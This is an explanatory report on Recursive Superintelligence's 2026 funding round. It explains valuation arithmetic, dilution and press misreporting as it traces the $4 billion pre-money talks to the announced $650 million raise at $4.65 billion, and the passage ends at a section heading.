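# Recursive Superintelligence's 2026 funding round and valuation

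## How a start-up sells shares and gets a valuation

Recursive Superintelligence (Recursive) is a start-up that eight AI researchers formed at the end of 2025 to build AI that improves itself. During 2026 it sold new shares in what press reports describe as a single financing. Bloomberg reported in January that Recursive was in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $4 billion, and the Financial Times reported in April that it had raised at least $500 million. On 13 May the company announced that it had raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion. The venture capital firms GV and Greycroft led the financing, and the chip makers Nvidia and AMD took part. In July Recursive signed a multi-year, $410 million agreement to run its research on Amazon's cloud.

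In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps build a better version of itself, which then does the same. Recursive describes a system that proposes ideas, runs experiments, checks the results and uses them to choose the next experiment, according to Amazon's press release *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI* (2026). AI research is its first subject, with other sciences to follow. The chief executive is Richard Socher, formerly chief scientist at the software company Salesforce. At its public launch, the company had fewer than 30 staff, in London and San Francisco, according to Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026). Recursive has no connection with Ricursive Intelligence, a start-up that works on chip design.

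The company named four investors. GV, formerly Google Ventures, is the venture capital arm of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Greycroft is a US venture capital firm. Nvidia is the leading maker of the chips that train and run AI systems. AMD Ventures invests for Advanced Micro Devices, one of Nvidia's competitors.

### Price, shares and stake

In a funding round, a company creates new shares and sells them to a group of investors on broadly the same terms. One of them, the lead investor, negotiates the terms with the company and usually puts in a large part of the money. The others invest on the terms the lead has agreed. The cash goes to the company, and founders who sell none of their own shares receive none of it. If an early employee sold existing shares to the same investors, that would be a secondary sale, and the cash would go to the employee instead of the company.

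Somebody has to decide what one new share costs. The two sides get there by agreeing on a value for the whole company before the investment, the pre-money valuation, and dividing it by the number of shares. Adding the new cash gives the post-money valuation. In Osborne Clarke's *Calculation of the purchase price in financing rounds*, the law firm explains that an investor expects a percentage of the company equal to its contribution divided by the post-money figure. So:

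- price per share = pre-money valuation ÷ shares before the round
- post-money valuation = pre-money valuation + new money
- new investors' stake = new money ÷ post-money valuation

A hypothetical company with 8 million shares agrees on a pre-money valuation of $80 million and raises $20 million. Each share costs $80 million ÷ 8 million, or $10, so $20 million buys 2 million new shares. The company now has 10 million shares and a post-money valuation of $100 million, and the new investors hold 20% of it.

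A founder with 6 million shares owned 75% of the company before the round and owns 60% after it, a drop called dilution. At the round's price, the founder's shares are worth $60 million both before and after, because the company received $20 million in cash for the new shares. Dilution leaves the founder with a smaller portion of the votes and of any future gain, but selling new shares at the agreed price doesn't by itself make the old shares worth less.

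Small changes in the terms move these numbers in ways that a headline can hide:

| Terms for the invented company | Price per share | New shares | Post-money valuation | New investors' stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million at $80 million pre-money | $10.00 | 2,000,000 | $100 million | 20% |
| $30 million at $80 million pre-money | $10.00 | 3,000,000 | $110 million | 27.3% |
| $20 million at $80 million post-money | $7.50 | 2,666,667 | $80 million | 25% |
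| $20 million at $80 million pre-money, after adding 1 million shares for staff | $8.89 | 2,250,000 | $100 million | 20% |

In the second row, the company raises more money than in the first, so its post-money valuation is $10 million higher, but its share price is the same. The third row shows the result if "an $80 million valuation" includes the new money. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, make the same comparison with smaller sums in a glossary of fundraising terms (SEC, 2024). In their example, $250,000 invested at a $1 million valuation buys 20% of the company if the valuation is pre-money and 25% if it is post-money.

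Press coverage often doesn't say whether a valuation is pre-money or post-money. Tech.eu reported a $4.65 billion valuation for Recursive on 13 May. Two days later, the Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted a New York Times article under the headline *Notable researchers join US$4bil effort to build self-improving AI* (2026). The two figures differ by the $650 million raised, so both can describe the same deal.

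The last row of the table depends on which shares are counted. Investors usually divide the valuation by the fully diluted total, which Silicon Legal's *Equity Financing Reference Sheet* (2025) defines as the number of shares that would exist if every option and convertible security became common stock. This total includes the whole option pool, which is the shares a company sets aside for its staff, even those not yet granted. If the company enlarges the pool before the round, investors divide the same $80 million by 9 million shares instead of 8 million. The new investors still get their 20%, but the founder with 6 million shares ends up with 53.3% instead of 60%, even though the headline valuation is the same.

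Many start-ups raise their first money through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares, or through SAFEs, which promise an investor shares later without fixing the number now. Both convert into stock at the next priced round. According to Mondaq's *Calculating share price with outstanding convertible notes or Safes*, dividing the pre-money valuation by the existing shares is then not enough to set the share price, because someone has to absorb the extra dilution. An outsider who knows a company's valuation but not its share count therefore can't work out the share price or tell whether it rose between two reports.

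The company and its investors negotiate the valuation. In the invented round, investors paid $20 million, and the $100 million comes from applying their price to 8 million shares that nobody sold. Varnum's *Understanding Pre-Money vs. Post-Money Valuation* (2023) notes that the price is normally for a new series of preferred stock. Preferred stock carries rights that common stock lacks, such as being paid first if the company is sold, and SEC staff write that investors usually pay a premium for those rights. Multiplying the preferred price by all the shares, including common stock, therefore tends to overstate what the whole company would sell for.

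### Oversubscription, strategic money and round labels

A round is oversubscribed when investors offer more than the company planned to accept. Suppose the invented company wants $20 million and receives offers of $35 million. It can still take only $20 million and sell each investor fewer shares than that investor wanted. It can take more money at the same price, which dilutes the existing owners further and raises the post-money valuation, as in the table's second row. Or it can ask the lead investor for a higher price.

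Chowdhry (2026) reported in *Recursive* that the company had announced a "heavily oversubscribed" round. This description is decent evidence that Recursive did not struggle to find buyers at its price. It is hard to judge how much more it shows, because it came from the seller, and investors who express interest commit to little until they sign a contract.

Nvidia and AMD are strategic investors, meaning they have a business interest in Recursive beyond the return on its shares. *Investing in Recursive*, published by USVC, a US fund that takes money from individual savers, counts "the chipmakers whose hardware Recursive runs on" among the strategic backers. An AI company spends heavily on compute, the chip capacity that trains and runs its systems, so a chip maker may get part of its investment back as sales. It could therefore rationally pay more for shares than an investor with nothing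 to sell. But GV and Greycroft led Recursive's round, and lead investors normally negotiate the price.

The first round is usually called the seed round. Later rounds are named after the series of preferred stock being sold, starting with Series A. SEC staff say in their glossary that Series A money often goes to a company with some customers and a proof of concept. They also state that the glossary is not a rule. No law sets what a company must have achieved, or how much it may raise, to use either name.

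Recursive's financing doesn't fit the usual description well. Its law firm, Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati (WSGR), called the $650 million a Series A, while USVC said the company had no publicly accessible product. GV, which co-led the round, described the funding only as "early" in *Recursive Superintelligence*. Ineffable Intelligence, the start-up of the AlphaGo researcher David Silver, raised $1.1 billion in a seed round, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu in *RSI赛道半年吸金超30亿美元* (2026). A seed round is supposed to come before a Series A and raise less money, but this one was about 1.7 times the size of Recursive's Series A.

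### From talks to an announcement

News reports use "raising", "has raised" and "valued at" for deals at very different stages. Talks come first, and most of what the public learns about them comes from people close to the talks, who usually speak to reporters anonymously. Recursive was at this stage in January 2026. According to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Socher was raising hundreds of millions of dollars in a round that could value the company at around $4 billion, and Socher told Axios that the company existed but said "I can't share too much". In November 2026 Bloomberg, citing unnamed people, reported that the coding start-up Cognition was in talks at a $75 billion valuation. CNA's *Cognition in talks for new funding at $75 billion valuation* repeated the warning that the details could change.

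If talks go well, they lead to a term sheet, a short outline of the price and main conditions that mostly doesn't commit either side yet. *Common investor terms*, a guide from the fundraising platform Fundable, describes the term sheet as non-binding and no guarantee that the investment will happen. The share purchase contract makes the deal binding.

In the United States, that contract can trigger a filing deadline. A company that sells shares privately under the exemptions known as Rules 504 and 506 must send the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) a notice called Form D within 15 days of the first sale. According to the SEC's *Filing a Form D Notice* (2024), the first sale happens when a contract irrevocably commits the first investor, so the deadline can pass before the last investor has signed or the money has moved. The notice includes the names of the company's executives, the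 size of the offering and the date of first sale, but not a valuation. Anyone can read it on EDGAR, the SEC's public database.

A missing Form D proves little, because a company that relies directly on the private-placement exemption in section 4(a)(2) of the Securities Act doesn't have to file one. Other companies don't file even though they're required to. The National Law Review described a case in which the SEC fined a group of firms $430,000 in total after nearly $300 million of offerings went unreported.

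British rules would require more disclosure. Under section 555 of the *Companies Act 2006*, a limited company must send the registrar a return within one month of allotting shares, including a statement of capital that gives the total number of shares and the rights of each class. An outsider needs the share count to work out a price per share from a valuation. Whether Recursive must file this return depends on which legal entity issued the shares. Tech.eu called the company London-based, but SiliconANGLE's *Recursive Superintelligence raises $650M to build self-improving AI models* (2026) gave its name as Recursive Superintelligence Inc., the form US corporations use. If that corporation issued the shares, opening a London office would not bring the round under section 555.

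A round closes when investors hand over the money and receive their shares, and it can close in parts. The reported amount and valuation can change before then, as they did in OpenAI's fundraising in November 2026. Early reports said the company was seeking about $30 billion at a valuation near $1.4 trillion. By 7 November, according to The Rio Times' *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion* (2026), investors had reportedly wired $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, as the first instalment of a round that might reach $20 billion. The newspaper found no written statement from OpenAI on any of it.

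A company chooses when to announce a funding round, and no law ties the announcement to the closing. Recursive announced its round on 13 May 2026, when it left stealth, the period in which a start-up works without a public launch. Figures that a company vouches for are more reliable than those from anonymous sources, but the company also chooses which figures to publish. GV and WSGR both repeated the $4.65 billion valuation, but neither stated a price per share or how much each investor had paid.

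A start-up can keep selling shares after it announces a round. Some time after 13 May, USVC wrote that it "is joining" Recursive's recently announced round at the same valuation, which may mean Recursive was still issuing shares. But USVC describes its purchase as an investment "exposing it to" Recursive, and it holds some companies through intermediate vehicles, so it may have bought into an entity that was already part of the round.

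## December 2025 to March 2026: the company is formed and seeks money at $4 billion

Recursive's founders incorporated a company in London at the end of 2025, according to a filing at Companies House, the UK's company register. The Financial Times cited the filing in April in *Months-old start-up Recursive Superintelligence raises $500mn for self-teaching AI* (2026). Claw Times gives the date as 31 December, which fits the Financial Times account. The day is less certain than the month, because the rest of the Claw Times article draws on other outlets' reporting. Pratty (2026), in *Four-month-old Recursive Superintelligence raises $500m*, also called the company London-based.

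Other sources give different founding dates. Preqin, a database of private investments, lists Recursive as a San Francisco company established in 2025. SiliconANGLE wrote that Socher founded it in 2026. The New York Times article in The Star called it six months old in mid-May, which would mean it started in November 2025, some weeks before the London filing. These dates can all be roughly right, because "founded" can refer to different events. The founders may have worked together, or set up a US corporation, before they registered anything in London.

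Public sources do not make clear which legal entity sold the shares in the 2026 round. A start-up with offices in two countries often has a parent company in one and a subsidiary in the other, and investors normally buy shares in the parent. The London company could be either. The "Inc." in SiliconANGLE's version of the name suggests a US parent, and the choice of a US law firm, WSGR, is weaker evidence for one. But WSGR's notice about the deal calls its client only "Recursive", and neither the notice nor the Financial Times article mentions a Form D.

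### The January talks

Socher discussed the company publicly before the press reported a valuation. In mid-January he told Axios at DLD, a conference in Munich, that he had started it with people who had done the most exciting research in the field over the past decade. He spoke about it again the following week at the World Economic Forum in Davos. His pitch, according to Axios, was that "AI is code, and AI can code", and that closing this loop correctly could automate the scientific method.

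Socher was seeking hundreds of millions of dollars at a valuation of roughly $4 billion, "not including the money put in", according to anonymous people familiar with the matter cited in Telecomlive's *Star AI researcher’s new lab in talks for $4 billion valuation*. They said GV and Greycroft were in discussions to lead the round. The details could change, according to the article. Ben's Bites, a technology newsletter, credits the article's opening sentence to Bloomberg. Startup Intros (2026), a site that lists funding rounds, dates the news of the talks to 23 January, about three weeks after the reported incorporation.

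The $4 billion was a pre-money valuation, meaning it did not include the money put in. The amount to be invested was vague, so the stake on offer was too. An investment of $200 million at that price would buy 4.8% of the company, and $900 million would buy 18.4%. Either way, the founders and staff would keep more than four-fifths of the company, which was a few weeks old.

Other sites lost some of this detail when they repeated the story. Axios gave the valuation as around $4 billion without saying it was pre-money. Startup Intros counted the talks as a completed round, although its entry describes the company as "in talks" and leaves the total raised blank. The AI news site Creati.ai confused the valuation with the cash when it wrote of a potential "$4 billion war chest" in *Richard Socher's New Lab "Recursive AI" Targets $4 Billion Valuation*.

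Without the new cash, the May valuation comes to the same $4 billion, so Bloomberg's sources had correctly given the price and named both eventual lead investors 110 days before the company's launch. The price therefore probably doesn't reflect anything Recursive achieved in the spring. None of the reports describes the two sides moving away from $4 billion and returning to it, though that is possible.

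Recursive was only partly secret during these months. The Financial Times reported in April that the company had still not officially announced its existence, but Socher had already discussed its work at two conferences and in a March interview with Thought Economics. In that interview he also argued that having several superintelligences would push the net risk of catastrophe towards zero.

### What investors could assess

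With no product to try and no sales to examine, investors had the founders' records and a research plan.

Socher had already sold one AI start-up, MetaMind, which Salesforce bought in 2016, according to Creati.ai. The World Economic Forum's *Richard Socher*, a short biography, ranks him as the third most-cited researcher in natural language processing, the field of getting computers to handle human language, with more than 240,000 citations. Such biographies tend to flatter, but anyone can check a citation count. The count is good evidence that other researchers built on his work, but much weaker evidence about whether a new company will succeed.

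You.com, the company Socher started after Salesforce, is a closer test of his ability to build a business. In June 2025 The Information reported that You.com, an AI search start-up pushing into business software, was in talks to raise money at a $1.4 billion valuation. SiliconANGLE put the valuation it received that year at $1.5 billion, and described its business as supplying the programming interfaces that AI models use to do research online. The company had therefore changed direction at least once. The $4 billion valuation Socher sought for Recursive was about 2.7 times You.com's, even though You.com already had a product to sell.

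Socher was still chief executive of You.com while Recursive was raising money. Axios gave him that title in January, and The Star did in May.

His co-founders probably explain the price better. Tim Rocktäschel, a professor at University College London, had been a principal scientist at Google DeepMind, where he worked on Genie, a system that generates interactive virtual worlds. Josh Tobin, Jeff Clune and Tim Shi had worked at OpenAI, and Yuandong Tian came from Meta. Many of the founders specialise in open-endedness, which The Star describes as building software that can pursue researchers' goals for days, months or even years. The company proposed to build something close to this. Another group with this experience would be hard to assemble, and an investor who waited for results might find that someone else had funded this one.

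GV later said it invested because of the team and the idea. In its view, training ever larger models on more data has worked, but AI also needs separate lines of progress to reach true reasoning and scientific discovery. GV presented the same line about AI being code that Socher had used in January as the company's core thesis. GV part-owns the company and was promoting it, so its account explains why it liked the plan but adds no independent evidence that the plan works.

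DeepMind's AlphaZero set a precedent in 2017 for machines that improve through their own practice when it learned chess and Go. But a chess program can easily check whether a move is legal and, at the end, whether it won. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told Axios that the real world is far messier than a game. AI research falls somewhere between a game and the real world. A program can measure whether a change raises a model's test score, but it is harder to establish that the higher score reflects a real improvement or that later changes will also help.

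That last difficulty matters most for the valuation. A system that improves itself a few times and then stalls is a useful research tool, but a large AI company could build something similar. Recursive's plan depends on continued gains. In April the Financial Times reported that the concept was still at the research stage and that nobody had shown it working over extended periods. Socher himself said in May that the technology would take years.

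Recursive also had competitors with far more money. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in 2025 that the company aimed to build a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Axios. An investor in January therefore had to believe both that AI could come to do most AI research and that a start-up could profit from this while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working towards it too.

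### Other young AI companies that winter

According to figures from the data company Crunchbase quoted by the Financial Times, start-ups worldwide raised $300 billion in the first quarter of 2026, while Recursive was looking for money. That was far more than in any earlier quarter. Very large deals for OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Waymo accounted for much of the total, so it is a poor guide to what a new research company could expect to raise. Other start-ups led by well-known researchers are a better comparison.

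*AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation* (Smith, 2025) reported that LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, was seeking money for a company he had not yet launched. Naveen Rao, who had sold one company to Intel and another to Databricks, founded Unconventional AI to build analog chips, which run neural networks using the physical behaviour of silicon instead of digital arithmetic. Fintool, a financial research site, described Unconventional AI's $475 million seed round as the first part of a possible $1 billion. Eric Zelikman left Elon Musk's xAI in September 2025 and started Humans&. Briefly's *Eric Zelikman, a top AI researcher who departed xAI in September* reported that he was seeking $1 billion at a $4 billion valuation. PYMNTS's *Former Google DeepMind Scientist Targets $4 Billion Valuation for New AI Lab* cited a February report in the Financial Times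 that David Silver wanted $1 billion for the company now called Ineffable Intelligence.

| Company | Stage | New money | Valuation | Pre- or post-money | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's start-up (AMI Labs) | Talks, December 2025 | – | About $3.5 billion | Unclear | Smith |
| Unconventional AI | Raised, December 2025 | $475 million | $4.5 billion | Unclear | Fintool |
| Recursive | Talks, January 2026 | Hundreds of millions | About $4 billion | Pre-money | Telecomlive |
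| Humans& | Listed, January 2026 | – | $4.48 billion | Probably post-money | Creati.ai |
| Ricursive Intelligence | Valuation reported by May 2026 | – | $4 billion | Unclear | The Star |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Talks, February 2026 | $1 billion | $4 billion | Pre-money | PYMNTS |

Creati.ai lists pre-money and post-money valuations together without marking which is which. The $4.48 billion figure for Humans& probably includes the new money, because it equals the $4 billion pre-money valuation Zelikman had reportedly sought plus the $480 million raised. If so, investors valued Humans& and Recursive the same before the new money went in. Unconventional AI's position is less certain. If its $4.5 billion valuation includes the $475 million it raised, its pre-money valuation was about $4.03 billion, also close to Recursive's. If not, its pre-money valuation was roughly an eighth higher than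 Recursive's.

Founders and investors probably arrived at these valuations from the cash each company needed and the stake its founders would give up. The companies were working on different things, including analog chips and self-improving software, so separate forecasts of their profits were unlikely to all come out near $4 billion. If a laboratory needs $1 billion and its founders will sell 20%, the post-money valuation has to be $5 billion and the pre-money valuation $4 billion. Those are the terms reported for Silver's company, and the calculation doesn't depend on its technology. Founders can also use the valuation from an earlier deal as their own asking price.

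The similarity is partly a result of selection, though, because Fintool grouped the companies by valuation, calling them "The $4 Billion Cohort". Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, had raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation in a 2025 seed round, according to Briefly. The comparison still supports the narrower claim that Recursive's valuation was high for a company without a product but ordinary that winter for one led by famous AI researchers.

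Ricursive Intelligence is easy to confuse with Recursive because their names differ by one letter and both have a reported valuation of $4 billion. Their businesses are also related. Ricursive uses AI to design chips, on the theory that better chips will train better AI, which can then design better chips. Fintool discussed both companies, along with Unconventional AI, as bets on AI hardware, although Recursive works on software. The New York Times warned readers not to confuse Ricursive with Recursive. A report about a $4 billion company with either name is about Recursive only if it mentions Socher and his co-founders, or a round led by GV and Greycroft.

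## April 2026: the report of at least $500 million

Twelve weeks after news of the talks came out, the Financial Times reported that Recursive had raised at least $500 million. People familiar with the financing told the paper that GV had led the round, that Nvidia had contributed, and that investors had valued the company at $4 billion, excluding the new capital. They added that demand was high enough for Recursive to raise as much as $1 billion in total. The company had about 20 staff.

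Some accounts date the article to Thursday 16 April and others to Friday 17 April. The audio version on the newspaper's Chinese-language site has a file name timestamped 02:44 UTC on Saturday 18 April, so the article was out by then. Friday is the better guess because it is closer to that timestamp and to the following Monday, when Pratty covered the story for the start-up news site Sifted, but Thursday is still possible.

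The valuation was the same as in January, but the amount of money and Nvidia's involvement were new. The article did not mention Greycroft, which January's sources had named alongside GV as a possible lead and which was a co-lead when the company announced the round in May. Greycroft may not have signed by mid-April, or the newspaper's sources may not have mentioned it.

### Who stood behind the figures

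The article mixes anonymous information with facts that anyone could check:

| Claim | Basis given by the Financial Times |
|---|---|
| Initial $500 million secured | People familiar with the financing |
| $4 billion valuation, excluding new money | People familiar with the financing |
| GV led and Nvidia contributed | People familiar with the financing |
| Total could reach $1 billion | People familiar with the financing |
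| Goal of AI that improves itself without human intervention | People familiar with the company's plans |
| About 20 staff | None stated |
| Incorporated in London at the end of 2025 | Companies House filing |

All of the newspaper's information about the money came from people it did not name. GV declined to comment, and Nvidia and Socher did not respond. Their silence is weak evidence for or against the report, since investors and founders often refuse to discuss private deals they have not announced.

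"People familiar with the financing" could mean company insiders, investors who had bought shares, or investors who wanted to. Several sources are more reliable than one, but these may all have been on the same side of the deal. The paper spoke to at least one person friendly to the company, someone "close to the start-up" who called the team "ridiculously strong". The article does not make clear whether that person also supplied any of the figures.

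It's also unclear whether "raised" in April meant signed contracts or only a term sheet. The paper said Recursive had secured the initial sum, which suggests contracts, but it gave no closing date and cited no document for the investment.

Socher had commented publicly on the numbers once, in a 9 April interview with Implicator.ai, an AI news site. He said the figures then circulating were "directionally right". This does not confirm the $500 million, because he said it about a week before the article in the Financial Times, which Pratty credits with breaking the news. The figures already in print were from January, chiefly the pre-money valuation of about $4 billion reported in *Richard Socher's New Lab "Recursive AI" Targets $4 Billion Valuation*.

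His remark makes it less likely that those figures were badly wrong, since Socher spoke on the record and knew the real terms. But "directionally right" would cover a valuation of $3.5 billion or $5 billion, and a founder who is still selling shares has little reason to correct a flattering number. He didn't confirm that anyone had signed a contract or address whether the round could reach $1 billion.

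### What $500 million or $1 billion would buy

The newspaper's sources gave one valuation and a range for the cash. If the pre-money valuation stays at $4 billion whatever the company raises, the range works out as follows:

| New money | Post-money valuation | New investors' total stake | Existing owners' stake | Stake held by the first $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $4.5 billion | 11.1% | 88.9% | 11.1% |
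| $750 million | $4.75 billion | 15.8% | 84.2% | 10.5% |
| $1 billion | $5 billion | 20.0% | 80.0% | 10.0% |

Doubling the investment doesn't quite double the new investors' stake, because the extra cash also raises the company's value. The share price is the same in every row, so if Recursive had raised the full $1 billion, newspapers could have reported a $5 billion valuation without anyone paying more per share than the first investors.

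The last column shows that early investors' stakes shrink along with the founders'. If GV, Nvidia and any other early investors had put in the first $500 million, they would have owned 11.1% of the company between them. A second $500 million from other investors would cut that to 10%, so early investors also care how much more the company accepts.

All of this assumes that later investors pay the same price per share, which is normal within a round but which the Financial Times did not state. If Recursive instead charged 25% more per share for the second $500 million, the company would be worth $5.625 billion just before that money arrived, and the later investors would get 8.2% instead of 10%. Existing owners would keep 81.6% instead of 80%. That gain is small for the work of negotiating a second set of terms, which may be one reason companies seldom do it.

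### Why a company might turn money away

Dilution is the most obvious reason for an AI laboratory to refuse half a billion dollars that it could spend on compute. In the table, raising $1 billion instead of $500 million reduces the existing owners' share by another 8.9 percentage points. If the company waits and later sells $500 million of shares at a pre-money valuation of $10 billion, the owners give up only 4.8%. But if the research stalls in the meantime, the next price may be lower, or there may be no buyers.

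A second cost comes from preferred stockholders' usual right to be paid first. Suppose Recursive raised $500 million on those terms, spent it, and then sold for $1 billion. The new investors could take back their $500 million, leaving $500 million for everyone else. If Recursive had raised and spent $1 billion, they could take the entire sale price. Recursive has not published the terms of its preferred stock, so this example only illustrates the usual terms.

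A small company may also struggle to spend this much money both quickly and well. With 20 staff, $500 million is $25 million per person and $1 billion is $50 million. Far more of this would go to chips than to salaries, but researchers need ideas worth testing before they can make good use of the chips. The existing owners give up part of their stake when the company raises the money, even if it then sits in the bank for two years.

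The founders also had strong reasons to take all the money on offer. The Financial Times noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had amassed tens of billions of dollars. A start-up with no revenue can't count on investors being as generous next year, and founders who doubted they would have results by then should have taken the full $1 billion at a $4 billion valuation. If the full amount was really available, taking less would have suggested that the founders were confident.

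### How much demand there was

It is hard to tell from the word "oversubscribed" how much money investors had offered, because the newspaper did not state how much Recursive had originally planned to accept. If the plan was $500 million, the round would be oversubscribed with offers of either $510 million or $2 billion. The claim that the total could reach $1 billion is more informative, but "could" and "as much as" make it an upper limit on what the sources thought possible. They did not claim that investors had committed that much.

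Investors also have a reason to ask for more shares than they want. For example, if three investors each want $200 million of a $500 million round and expect the company to cut their requests in half, each will ask for $400 million. The company then has requests for $1.2 billion, although the three want only $600 million in total. If it offered them everything they had asked for, some would probably take less.

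The people who described the demand may also have benefited from doing so, because the round was apparently still open in April and reports of competition for shares can persuade hesitant investors to commit sooner.

The unchanged price is another reason for caution. A seller can usually charge more when buyers want twice as many shares as it planned to offer, yet Recursive's pre-money valuation was the same in April as in January. Demand could still have been strong, since GV may have settled the price before the other investors arrived, and the founders may have cared more about choosing their shareholders than about getting the highest price.

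Strong interest was at least plausible. According to the Financial Times, venture investors hoped that new research laboratories could try novel approaches more quickly while OpenAI and Anthropic were busy expanding ChatGPT and Claude. This argument fits Recursive less well than a laboratory working on something the large companies have ignored, since OpenAI had publicly set a goal of building an automated AI researcher, but it still explains why several funds might want a share in a group like Recursive.

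Recursive announced $650 million in May, so it took $150 million of the additional $500 million the sources thought possible. It may have declined the rest, or some of the interest may never have turned into contracts. Outsiders can't tell which without a list of offers and signed commitments.

### How the story changed in retelling

Some of the loose wording began with the Financial Times, which left "at least" out of its headline and wrote underneath that the group "secures $4bn in deal with Google's venture arm and Nvidia". A reader who saw only those two lines could conclude that Recursive had received $4 billion in cash.

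Pratty attributed the story properly but wrote that Recursive had raised $500 million at a $4 billion valuation, leaving out "at least" and "pre-money". A reader who took the valuation as post-money would calculate a pre-money valuation of $3.5 billion and a 12.5% stake for the new investors. That stake is close to correct, but the implied share price is an eighth too low.

On the same day, Fundbat's *Weekend Funding Roundup* (2026) gave the valuation as $4.5 billion. This figure adds the new money to the pre-money valuation. Fundbat did the same for Anthropic, listing its valuation as $355 billion when Amazon invested $5 billion at a pre-money valuation of $350 billion. The figure for Recursive is correct if the company had raised exactly $500 million.

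The Decoder's *Self-improving AI startup Recursive Superintelligence pulls in $500 million* kept the newspaper's "at least" and "pre-money", and described $1 billion as a total the company could end up with. It made one small error, writing that nobody had tested the concept over long periods, when the newspaper had written that nobody had proven it. PixelMind AI, which lists The Decoder as its source, then turned the possible $1 billion total into a plan, describing the $500 million as part of a broader effort to raise up to $1 billion.

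The $650 million that Recursive announced in May was 30% more than a $500 million target but 35% less than a $1 billion target. The Financial Times article better supports $500 million as the original target, because its sources attributed the larger sum to unexpected demand.

PixelMind AI also described GV and Nvidia as jointly "underwriting" the deal, which in effect made Nvidia a co-lead. The newspaper had named GV as the only lead and called Nvidia a contributor. PixelMind AI's wording makes Nvidia, a chip supplier, look responsible for the price, but there is no evidence that Nvidia negotiated it. The same page correctly predicted a public launch around mid-May, which the newspaper had not reported, so the page wasn't merely a careless copy of the newspaper's report.

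Reports also labeled the round differently. Enterprise DNA (2026) wrote that Recursive had closed a "pre-Series A" round, Fundbat called it a seed, and PixelMind AI called it a "mega-seed". The original article used no label. "Pre-Series A" usually means a smaller round between the seed and the Series A, so it suggests an earlier seed round that none of these accounts describes. Recursive's law firm later called the financing a Series A. "Closed" is also doubtful, because the newspaper's sources expected more money to come in. Tech Jacks Solutions' *GV and Nvidia Back Four-Month-Old AI Startup in $500M Round* was more careful, noting that both the type of round and the oversubscription were unconfirmed.

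The worst error was to confuse Recursive Superintelligence with Ricursive Intelligence, a chip-design start-up. On 21 April, Caproasia's *UK AI Lab Startup Ricursive Intelligence Raised $500 Million* (2026) credited the money to Ricursive and listed that company's founders and investors. Ricursive therefore appeared to have raised a $300 million Series A in January and a $500 million Series A in April. Nvidia's investment in both companies would have made the mistake easier to miss.

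Ricursive Intelligence (2026) had announced its round on 26 January, three days after the news of Recursive's talks. It raised $300 million at a $4 billion post-money valuation, in a round led by the venture firm Lightspeed. Its pre-money valuation was therefore $3.7 billion, $300 million below Recursive's, although headlines gave both companies the same $4 billion figure.

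## May 2026: the company announces $650 million at $4.65 billion

Recursive first confirmed its financing on 13 May 2026, in a statement on social media. It had raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion, and GV and Greycroft had led the round. BusinessCloud, a British business news site, reported that in the statement the company cited "major participation" from AMD Ventures and Nvidia and said its team had more than 25 people. LinkedIn still showed no members associated with the company.

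GV wrote that it co-led the "early $650M funding", and WSGR, the company's law firm, named the same leads and chip makers in a notice dated 13 May. This is much better evidence than the anonymous sourcing in April, because both firms know the terms and were willing to be named. Neither is independent of Recursive, but the parties to a private deal agree the valuation between themselves, so few outsiders could have confirmed it.

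Recursive had worked with at least one newspaper on the launch. A New York Times photographer took a picture of five of the eight founders in the San Francisco office on 12 May, according to the caption in The Star. The article put the staff at fewer than 30 and the company said "more than 25", which means 26 to 29 people, up from about 20 in April. The article also listed Peter Norvig, a long-serving research director at Google and co-author of a standard AI textbook, as a hire, but The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026) calls him an adviser.

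The launch material described the plan in more detail than earlier reports had. GV wrote that the first goal was a system with the capability of "50,000 PhDs", which would work on AI research before turning to other sciences. The Next Web reported that Recursive aimed to launch a "Level 1" autonomous training system publicly in mid-2026 and would spend part of the money on compute. The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* noted that the company had not yet published any concrete technical results.

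### How $4 billion became $4.65 billion

The valuation in the January and April reports and the one in the May announcement differ by the amount of money raised:

- pre-money valuation reported in January and April: $4 billion
- new money announced in May: $0.65 billion
- post-money valuation: $4 billion + $0.65 billion = $4.65 billion
- new investors' combined stake: $0.65 billion ÷ $4.65 billion = 14.0%

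The founders, staff and any earlier investors keep the other 86.0%, which is worth $4 billion at the round's price, the same as before the investment.

This reconciliation is an inference, because Recursive did not publish a pre-money valuation or say whether the $4.65 billion included the new cash. The closest statement is SiliconANGLE's report that, according to Recursive, "the investment values it at $4.65 billion", which suggests but does not confirm that the figure is post-money.

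The arithmetic is more persuasive evidence that $4.65 billion is the post-money valuation. Subtracting the $650 million raised leaves $4 billion, the kind of round number people settle on in a negotiation. If $4.65 billion were the pre-money valuation, the post-money valuation would be $5.3 billion and the new investors would own 12.3%. With the same number of shares, they would also have paid 16% more per share than the April report implied. That is possible, but the increase in the valuation since April would then have matched the cash raised by coincidence.

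The figures also suggest that the later investors paid no more per share than the earlier ones. If the first $500 million came in at a pre-money valuation of $4 billion, the company was then worth $4.5 billion, and a further $150 million at the same share price would bring that to the announced $4.65 billion. If the later investors had paid 10% more per share, the company would have been worth $4.95 billion before their money and $5.1 billion after it, and Recursive would surely have preferred to announce the higher figure.

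So the headline valuation could rise by $650 million without anyone paying more for a share. The share price may still have moved if the number of shares changed between January and May. With 5% more shares, for example, the same $4 billion valuation would have meant a price about 4.8% lower. January's figure was also only under discussion, and no report shows that anyone bought shares then, so there may be no earlier purchase to compare with.

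Some sources put the amount slightly higher. Tech.eu wrote "over $650m", and WSGR used "$650 million" in its headline but "over $650 million" in the text. The excess was probably small. If the pre-money valuation was exactly $4 billion and the company rounded its $4.65 billion post-money valuation to the nearest $10 million, the new money was at most about $655 million.

### Why the New York Times could report $4 billion

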